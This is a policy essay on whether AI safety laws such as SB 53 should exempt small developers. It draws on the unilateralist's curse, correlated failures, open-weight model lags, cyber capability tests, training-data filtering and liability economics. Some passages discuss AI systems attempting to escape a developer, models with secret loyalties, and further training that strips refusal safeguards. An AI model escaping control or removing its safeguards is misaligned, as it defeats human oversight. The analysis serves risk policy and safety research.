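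Supporters of wider competition most fear a seizure of power. Forethought argues that having several projects makes a coup harder, partly because more independent experts could expose a model with secret loyalties to its makers. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that multiple projects would relieve much of the worry about a single dominant one. On this view, a group can seize power only if every rival fails to stop it, as in the second formula.

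That protection depends on rivals staying close in capability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement and the first project to build AGI decides what happens next. Rivals a few months behind would then offer little resistance. Adding another project that might win could raise the risk if its leaders were more likely than the others to abuse their position. Forethought's best guess is that one Western project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but it calls the question very uncertain.

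For laws on small developers, the newcomers that matter are those that could act as a check on the leading developers. A frontier startup might do this, as might a trailing open-weight developer if the leader's advantage is small, but a company that sells contract summaries made by a leader's model cannot.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

The first formula concerns accidents, but a similar one applies to deliberate decisions by well-meaning people. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts only if it judges that the action would do more good than harm. These judgments contain errors, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

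For example, suppose several laboratories could publish the weights of a powerful model, and publication would do harm, with a net value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory mistakes publication for a benefit 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent with four laboratories and 97 percent with twenty, even though none of them is selfish or biased and their average estimate is roughly right.

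In one historical case, the settler Thomas Austin imported a few European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse requires that each member can act without the others' consent, that the result is the same whoever acts, and that their errors are at least partly independent. If every laboratory relies on the same flawed risk assessment, they will mostly make the same mistake, so each additional laboratory adds less danger. The curse is milder when someone can undo the action, but nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The reverse problem occurs when every member has to cooperate, because the most pessimistic one can then block something good.

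Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. Members can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, because a member who alone favors the action has probably overestimated its value. Or they can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

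Under the second remedy, if actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors do, four members do best by each acting only when their own estimate exceeds 1. In the publication example, this lowers the chance of a harmful release from 50 to about 9 percent. When publication would be good, with a true value of +1, at least one of the four still publishes 94 percent of the time.

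Better testing has the same effect on harmful releases. If tests halve the typical error, the chance that one of four laboratories publishes is again about 9 percent, even if none of them raises its standard. Free public testing for small developers could therefore offset some of the danger of having more of them. Exempting them from risk assessment does not reduce their errors. Deference is harder to arrange, since SB 53 requires no approval before a release. Bostrom and colleagues also note that national laws can shift the problem to the level of countries, because the most optimistic government will permit what the others forbid.

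*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not favor conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissenters have often brought about progress their contemporaries opposed, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess independence did good. The objection carries weight for ordinary research and whistleblowing, where society can survive a mistake and learn from it. It is much weaker for an action that could kill millions of people, because the benefits of many other actions would not make up for one such error.

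### Failures that happen together

Both formulas assume that developers fail independently, but developers that use the same base model, training method or supplier can share a fault.

Suppose each provider fails with a total probability of 10 percent, but half of that comes from a common fault that disables all of them at once. Let k be the chance of the common fault, 5 percent, and q the chance that a provider fails for its own reasons when the common fault is absent, about 5.3 percent. The chance that all n fail is

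k + (1 − k)·q^n

and the chance that at least one fails is

k + (1 − k)·[1 − (1 − q)^n]

| Providers | All fail: independent | All fail: common fault | At least one fails: independent | At least one fails: common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 27% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 41% | 28% |

With a common fault, the chance that all providers fail never drops below 5 percent. Adding providers beyond the second barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the common fault would nearly halve it.

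A shared fault also means that extra developers add less risk when one failure is enough, because the failures tend to happen together. It therefore weakens the arguments both for and against having more developers. If all developers used the same training method and that method sometimes produced uncontrollable AI, an extra developer would add little to the chance that someone lost control. But the other developers' systems would also be poor defenses, since they would probably have the same flaw.

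Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more when two models share a provider or a base architecture. More accurate models also have more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a different company name or architecture is weak evidence of independence, and recommends comparing how the models behave. Giving the same wrong answer to a test question is very different from causing the same catastrophe, so these results don't provide a value for k. But they suggest that p^n is too optimistic for a customer that relies on three leading models.

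Links between failures can also reduce risk. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model of the risk from many AI systems at one developer, partly because the developer can react to failed attempts. Suppose ten systems would each try to escape, with a 10 percent chance of success, and the developer would catch every failed attempt. The formula gives a 65 percent chance of at least one escape. If the developer shuts down all its systems after the first attempt it catches, the chance is only 10 percent, because the other systems get to try only if the first one escapes. Separate companies get this protection only if the one that catches an attempt warns the others and they act on the warning. Removing incident reporting for small developers would therefore reduce safety more than the small number of incidents at each company suggests.

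The first formula also overstates the danger of misuse when a newcomer's model adds little risk beyond that of existing models. This does not apply to accidents, because a developer that trains a system it cannot control creates a new danger even if ten others have already trained equally capable systems safely.

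## Open-weight models and the spread of capability

How much a newcomer's model adds to the risk of misuse depends on which open-weight models people can already download for free. Open-weight models also matter more to small developers than to large ones. A startup that cannot pay for a frontier training run can start from someone else's weights, and a little-known laboratory can attract users by releasing its own. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes a far more crowded field of open ones, although most users choose from only a few of them.

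After publishing a model's weights, a developer also cannot withdraw downloaded copies or see how people use them. This makes SB 53's incident reporting requirement less effective for open-weight models and testing before release more important. Exempting a small developer from testing is therefore riskier if it publishes its weights than if it keeps them private.

### How capability spreads

The simplest way for capability to spread is for people to download open-weight models, but hardware limits who can run the largest ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, almost 90 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most people therefore use such a model through a company that runs it on large servers. That company could watch for misuse,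 but New York's law expressly excludes companies that only host other developers' models.

The hardware barrier doesn't last long. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

Anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Some people do this to build specialized products, and others to remove safeguards. Most safeguards in an open-weight model are trained tendencies to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo them. Once one person does this and publishes the modified copy, anyone else can download it.

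Imitation, or distillation, works even when the stronger model is closed, because it requires only that model's answers, not its weights. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable. If Kratsios is right, a closed American model helped improve a Chinese model that anyone can download. A frontier startup that monitors its customers less carefully than Anthropic does could speed up the development of open-weight models in the same way.

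### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch AI's method to hacking ability alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has also estimated how far open-weight models lag in hacking.

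| | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4–7 months |

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. It then grew by a day each day, and it will shrink when somebody publishes the weights of a better model. AISI's range is four to seven months because GLM-5.2 did better on short, narrow tasks than on long attacks against simulated networks.

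These figures probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public data and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap is likely smaller on public benchmarks because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, or train on web pages that contain them. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have reached a given score earlier with models they had not yet released.

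Even so, the lag is short compared with the pace of legislation. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model may have it by the summer, but California reviews the definitions in SB 53 only once a year. The lag gives some warning, since tests of today's closed models indicate what people will be able to download in a few months.

### Who makes them, and in what sense they are small

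Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. The four from 2026 are Moonshot's Kimi K3 and three GLM models from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. By Raschka's measure, it was 177 days behind the closed frontier and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

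Moonshot and Z.ai have little revenue compared with Google or Amazon, but their models are large. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) in its stock market listing prospectus. That is less than a tenth of SB 53's revenue threshold, although Z.ai released its strongest models later. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3, which had 671 billion in total.

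Amazon is large by revenue and staff, but its model Ergo may be small by training compute. Raschka lists Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, its initial training would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, some 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Later training also counts toward the threshold, but Ergo could well be below it. A rule based on compute might therefore leave out Ergo. A rule based on revenue would treat Amazon as large and Z.ai, at its 2024 size, as small.

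### Tests and attacks

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its earlier tests of DeepSeek's models mostly revealed weak safeguards. Its 2026 tests focused on hacking ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

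In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. One test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on this test, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The Decoder's article suggests that training on closed models' answers may explain the gap. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a developer that imitates them would pick up their general skills more easily than their hacking skills.

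The gap narrowed quickly once Moonshot trained K3 further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the new version with a closed Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally well on three simulated networks with stronger defenses than before, and neither could complete the hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag has roughly held while the hacking ability of free models has risen. July's accurate finding no longer reflected what people could download by November.

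Developers of open-source software such as the Firefox browser often publish a security fix before the update reaches users. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Skilled attackers could already do this, but they needed more time and money.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine software originally designed for authorized security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized online access to AI models. One of these security-testing programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

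The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are easy to detect, at least for now, and though they are a serious problem, they are far from a catastrophe. Nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to open weights without a breakdown between open models and resold access. But the attacks do show that attackers will use a capable model soon after it becomes cheap. If a later model could help with something much worse, its developer should not expect a long delay before somebody tried.

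### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Since users can remove a safeguard that only makes a model refuse, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

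| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts to the new training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of what that training had added since K3. One reason may be that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot AI wanted to improve. Another is that the cuts came too late to remove anything K3 had already learned, since the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3.

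*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a more thorough approach, which was to filter knowledge related to biological weapons out of the training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents containing words from a list of suspicious terms, and a small AI model then selected which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

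They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on texts about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best alternatives could withstand.

The protection has limits. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A well-equipped group could also train for longer than 300 million tokens, which is less than a thousandth of what the models originally learned from. The result may not carry over to Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters, because a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

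Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts that appear in a limited number of documents, while a model that can write and debug complex software has most of what it needs to find flaws in it. Filtering is cheap for a small developer if someone else supplies the filter. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $10 million training run, the developer pays $100,000. A public body could support compliance by sharing a tested filter, and the effect would remain in the model after release, unlike refusals, which later users can train away. But filtering has to happen before training, so it does little for someone who modifies a model that already has the knowledge.

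### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics of open weights should focus on how much risk open models add to what already exists. Many studies showed that an open model could help with something harmful, such as writing fraudulent emails, but didn't examine how much harder the task would be with a search engine or a closed model. The paper proposed that studies identify the threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and then show how much risk open models add, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

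Kapoor and colleagues used this framework to examine studies of seven kinds of misuse, and found too little research to determine the marginal risk of open models. They considered the marginal risk low for the automatic discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. But they found that open image models had clearly made it easier to create fake sexual images of real people.

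The framework remains sound, but the answer for hacking has changed. In early 2024, free models added little to what a competent attacker could already do. By late 2026, K3.1 Pro could solve four-fifths of the tasks in Moonshot's test, and attackers were using open models in real campaigns. The NCSC found that the tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker but make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Marginal risk includes the number of attacks as well as what each can do, so a tool that makes a familiar attack ten times cheaper can add a lot of harm.

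Resold access to closed models somewhat weakens the case against open weights, because attackers who can buy it illegally would have some help even without open models. However, the developer of a closed model can find and cut off the accounts behind the resale.

Timing makes the argument more precise. Suppose that an ability causes expected harm h for each month that anyone can download it, and that without a certain release, another developer would publish an equal model T months later. The release then adds roughly

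h × T

If an open-weight model enables $20 million of harm a month and is released three months before another developer would have published an equal one, the release adds $60 million of harm. If another developer published an equal model the day before, the release adds almost nothing.

This reasoning is incomplete when several developers are in the same position. Two companies might be ready to publish equally dangerous models on the same day, when nobody else would do so for a year. Each can correctly argue that its release adds nothing, because the other will publish anyway. Together, the two releases add a year of harm, or $240 million in this example. A law that bound both companies would prevent that harm, but exempting either one would let all of it happen.

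Moonshot's decision comes close to this. The company made its cuts so that K3.1 Pro would not advance what free models can do, and the released model scored slightly below DeepSeek's, so by that test it added little. But every developer that uses the best existing free model as its standard can release something equally capable, and if a single competitor ignores the standard and releases a more capable model, the standard rises for everyone.

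### Benefits for defenders and researchers

Open weights have benefits that a law could destroy. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favors open models, begins with two examples. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium released a national model with its data and training code. A rule that covered every open-weight developer would burden projects like these, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

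Safety research bears on catastrophic risk more directly. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it, change it and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has lost interest. A company that offers only a closed model decides what outsiders may study and for how long. But even with open weights, researchers who want to study data filtering still have to train their own models, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla examined included full information about the training data.

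Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an AI company. Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

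Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk, calls this overstated, noting that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon of Britain's NCSC made a similar point in September, when he warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate since June, and attacks had not yet risen to match. The rise that the NCSC reported in November began that same month. AI already helps defenders find flaws, but installing the fixes remains the weakest part of their defense.

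Defenders could get much of the benefit without open weights if closed developers gave them early access to new models. They would then have several months to repair flaws before an open-weight model could find them. Early access would suit large software companies better than small hospitals or volunteers who maintain widely used programs, whom developers would have to find and vet first.

### When the best open models come from abroad

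An American exemption can affect only developers subject to American law. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese, so it would still have been available if every American open-weight model had disappeared. Without the Chinese models, the best would have been Amazon's, and open-weight capability would have been about three months further behind.

Opponents of strict rules conclude that such rules only change where dangerous models come from. An attacker doesn't care where a model was made, and a downloaded copy of a Chinese model such as Kimi works the same in Ohio as in Beijing. On this view, strict American rules make the country lose the benefits of its own open models without reducing the danger.

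The argument is strong as long as foreign developers are ahead and keep publishing, but it is weaker as an account of what compliance costs have done so far. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 all came out before SB 53's duties began in January 2026, so the law cannot have caused the rise of Chinese open models. SB 53 also does not restrict the publication of weights. Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" in the summer of 2026, and The Next Web reports that a new, voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks does not seem to cover open models. American developers have stronger reasons than compliance to keep their best models closed, chiefly that they can charge for them, and relief for small developers would not change those reasons.

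Domestic rules may also affect foreign models. If Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American closed models, better monitoring of customers in America would slow the Chinese open models. Better security would also help, since a foreign laboratory that stole a closed model's weights could catch up at once. Duties to protect weights and monitor customers therefore matter even if the open models are foreign, and an exemption that weakened these duties at a frontier startup could make foreign open models better.

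The opposite reply is that compliance relief would add capable American releases. Under the formula h × T, an American release adds danger only if it comes before an equal foreign one. A new model at Ergo's level would add almost no danger through its general ability, because Kimi is already better. A model that matched the closed frontier would make that level of ability freely available about three months early by Raschka's measure, and six or seven months early for hacking by Epoch AI's. The effect could be larger, since developers everywhere would immediately start copying and modifying the new model.

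The company most able to release an open-weight model stronger than those already available is a well-funded frontier startup that wants to become known quickly, and SB 53 imposes only its lighter duties on such a company. Few companies fit this description, but one would be enough to spread a new capability. Lowering compliance costs is more likely to bring in open-weight followers, whose models would usually be weaker than those people can already download.

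Specialized ability also matters. A small company might take a free model and train it on data about viruses or industrial control systems, producing a model that scores below Kimi on every general index but above it on one dangerous subject. Foreign developers may not be about to publish an equivalent, so T could be years instead of months. *Modifiers* of this kind are also the developers whose entry depends most on compliance costs, and existing laws barely cover them. A test limited to the dangerous subject would cost such a company little, but it would have to happen before release to do any good.

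## Whether small developers take less care

Whether a small company would run such a test if no law required it depends partly on how much it could lose. A company pays for the harm it causes only up to the value of what it owns. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause is *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company has too little reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 loses no more from an accident that leads to a $100,000 court judgment than from one that leads to a $30,000 judgment.

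### What a company has to lose

Suppose a company with $20 million in assets could cause a $1 billion loss, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of this from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so it is well worth its price to society. But the company can lose at most $20 million, so the precaution saves it only $100,000, and it makes more money by doing without. In general, a company that cares only about money takes a precaution if

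Δp × min(y, L) > c

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, y the company's assets, L the loss it could cause and c the cost of the precaution. With the figures above, the precaution pays only for a company with more than $200 million.

| Company's assets | What halving the 1% risk saves it if the loss is $1 billion | If the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
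| $500 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 billion | $5 million | $500 million |
| Saving to society | $5 million | $5 billion |

A company with $100 billion has the right incentive to prevent a $1 billion loss, because it would have to pay in full, but too little incentive to prevent a $1 trillion loss, because it could pay only a tenth. Suppose delaying a model by six months cost the company $1 billion and cut the risk of the larger loss from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would prevent $5 billion in expected losses to society, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $500 million, so the company would lose money by waiting. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would exceed any developer's assets, so large companies also have too little incentive to prevent one. Size matters most for cheap precautions, which a large company has reason to take but a small one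 may not.

The same limit affects which projects companies start. A project with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss has an expected harm of $10 million. If it would earn $3 million, nobody should start it, but the $20 million company goes ahead because its own expected loss is only $200,000.

The figures so far are based on strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so taking the $1 million precaution removes its whole expected bill instead of half. The precaution is then worth its cost for any company with more than $100 million. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives judgment-proof companies the stronger incentive, although in this example it is still too weak to make the company with $20 million take the precaution. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what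 proper care is, which is far from settled for frontier AI.

Revenue is a poor guide to which AI developers are judgment-proof. In the model from *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), a bankrupt company's shareholders lose its entire market value. By that measure, a frontier startup valued at $3 billion has $3 billion at stake even if it has no revenue, while a hobbyist who modifies a downloaded AI model has almost nothing at stake.

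Beard (1990) argued that judgment-proof companies may take more care than they should. Such a company would lose its remaining money in an accident anyway, so each dollar it spends on safety effectively costs it less than a dollar. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that sensible owners would pay spare money out to themselves instead of leaving it in the company. Startups seldom pay anything out, so Beard's assumption that the money stays in the company fits them better than it fits most businesses. But the effect is tiny when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a dollar spent on safety has an expected cost to the company of 99 cents.

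Developers have reasons to take care besides the fear of paying damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that market forces discipline companies whose products hurt their own customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also expects overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Penalties for accidents will not deter founders who are sure their model is safe.

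Safety regulation has an advantage over liability here because it requires a company to take precautions before anything goes wrong, however few assets the company has. Shavell lists regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, along with criminal penalties and compulsory insurance. Exempting small companies therefore removes regulation where the threat of damages is weakest. How much this matters depends on the rule. SB 53 lets developers decide how strict their safety frameworks are, so requiring a careless startup to write one might produce only a lax framework.

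### Evidence from other dangerous industries

If small companies have less to lose, dangerous work should move toward them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this with data on small companies that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. Legal changes in the early 1970s had sharply increased what companies might owe workers who became ill. Ringleb and Wiggins measured an industry's danger by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. More small companies entered the more dangerous industries after liability rose. They suggest that large companies had moved hazardous steps of production into separate small ones, which might no longer exist when workers became ill years later.

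Shipping is a similar example. A 1990 law effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills, and some shippers responded by dividing their fleets so that one spill could not bankrupt the whole business. Van 't Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. Some of that increase may have come before the law.

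Other research complicates this account. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies facing new liability for carcinogens tended to grow by buying large, unrelated businesses. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic pollution in American states, found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. The tanker figures and the data on new companies show who does dangerous work, but they do not directly measure how carefully it is done.

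Whether liability would push dangerous AI work toward small companies depends on how the number of accidents grows with company size. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, small companies have the advantage if a company twice as large has twice as many accidents, because bankruptcy reduces what small companies pay. Large companies have the advantage if they have no more accidents than small ones, because they can spread the cost of each accident over more sales. AI could fit either case. The risk of losing control of a model during training hardly depends on how many customers the developer has, but the risk of customer misuse grows with the number of customers.

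Deaths at work are a more direct measure of care. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, analyzed 17,481 deaths that the US workplace safety agency OSHA investigated between 1992 and 2001. They expected small companies to be more dangerous because small companies have less in-house expertise, pay lower fines and save less on insurance by preventing injuries. In most industries, work sites with fewer than 20 employees did have much higher death rates than large sites. But when the researchers separated the size of a site from the size of its company, the result for small companies surprised them.

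| Employees in the whole company | Deaths per 100,000 workers at manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 employees | At sites with 20 to 49 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 3.4 | – |
| 20 to 49 | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| 50 to 99 | 24.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 to 249 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| 250 to 499 | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 to 999 | 21.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 |

Mendeloff and colleagues found that small sites were safest when they were the whole company and most dangerous when they belonged to medium-sized companies. The only explanation they could think of, which they call speculative, is that an owner who works at the site may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager does. Companies may also put inherently more dangerous work at their small sites.

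The founders of an AI startup also work beside their staff, and might notice carelessness that executives of a large company would miss. But the factory owner protects people he sees every day, while the victims of an AI catastrophe would mostly be strangers to the founders. A medium-sized AI company could be worse placed than either a startup or a large company, with neither the founder's close attention nor a safety department, just as mid-sized firms spend a larger share of their wages on compliance than small or large firms do.

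OSHA does not routinely inspect workplaces with fewer than 11 employees. According to RAND, which published the full study, death rates at these exempt workplaces fell at least as fast over time as those at larger ones, which casts doubt on whether ending the exemption would save lives. Other research cited in the study found that inspections prevented a larger share of injuries at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees than at larger ones, but only when inspectors found serious violations and imposed penalties. Inspections without penalties had no effect or made matters slightly worse, perhaps because managers concluded that nothing was wrong.

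Small AI developers are often new, which adds its own risks. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* cites a study of Ontario companies from 1998 to 2002, which had 13 percent more injuries that caused missed workdays in their first two years than later. The difference is modest and should shrink as a company gains experience, but a model released in a company's first year can still cause harm after the company has learned to be more careful.

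### A pharmacy that regulators spared

The New England Compounding Center, a family-owned pharmacy in Massachusetts, mixed drugs in forms that ordinary manufacturers did not supply. In 2012 it shipped a fungus-contaminated steroid that doctors injected into patients' spines and joints. Pew's *Oversight Improves After Contaminated Compounded Drugs Killed Dozens, but Risks Remain* (2017) reports that about 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died.

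Regulators had known about problems at the company for ten years. The Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012) recounts that two patients developed meningitis-like symptoms in 2002 after injections of the same steroid. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found bacteria in 5 of 16 unused vials. It recommended that the state stop production until the company could make its drugs dependably, but otherwise deferred to the state pharmacy board. In 2004 the board proposed a public reprimand and three years of monitoring. The company's lawyer objected that a reprimand would lead to inquiries in other states, and that "the attendant legal and administrative costs will be devastating". In 2006 the board settled for an outside evaluator and a suspended probation, which it did not make public. The evaluator found that the company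 did not require hand washing and that four of eight gloves had holes, but called the company largely compliant about three months later.

Opponents of exemptions have this danger in mind. The company argued that it could not afford the consequences of stricter oversight, and the regulator gave way. It had few owners but was licensed to ship drugs to at least 45 states, so its reach far exceeded its resources. An AI startup whose model millions of people download would be in a similar position. The victims' compensation also illustrates the judgment-proof problem. Only about $50 million of the $200 million settlement came from the pharmacy's former owners, according to WBUR (2015). The rest came from others who paid to avoid liability, including a clinic that gave the injections and a company that cleaned the pharmacy.

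However, one disaster doesn't show how often small companies are careless, and large companies have had disasters too. BP was rich enough to pay more than $60 billion after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. BP and two large contractors had plenty to lose, but the presidential commission that investigated blamed the disaster on management failures at all three.

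### How AI developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of AI developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in the areas they knew best. Each company's overall score is an average on the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

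| Company | Base | Score and grade | Has a published safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | Yes | No |
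| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | No | No |

This only partly supports the view that small developers take less care. The leaders are large companies, and DeepSeek and Mistral, which rank below them, are much smaller. But Alibaba, Meta and xAI also rank below the leaders. Alibaba and Meta are among the largest technology companies in the world, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments and no procedure that linked its danger thresholds to decisions about release.

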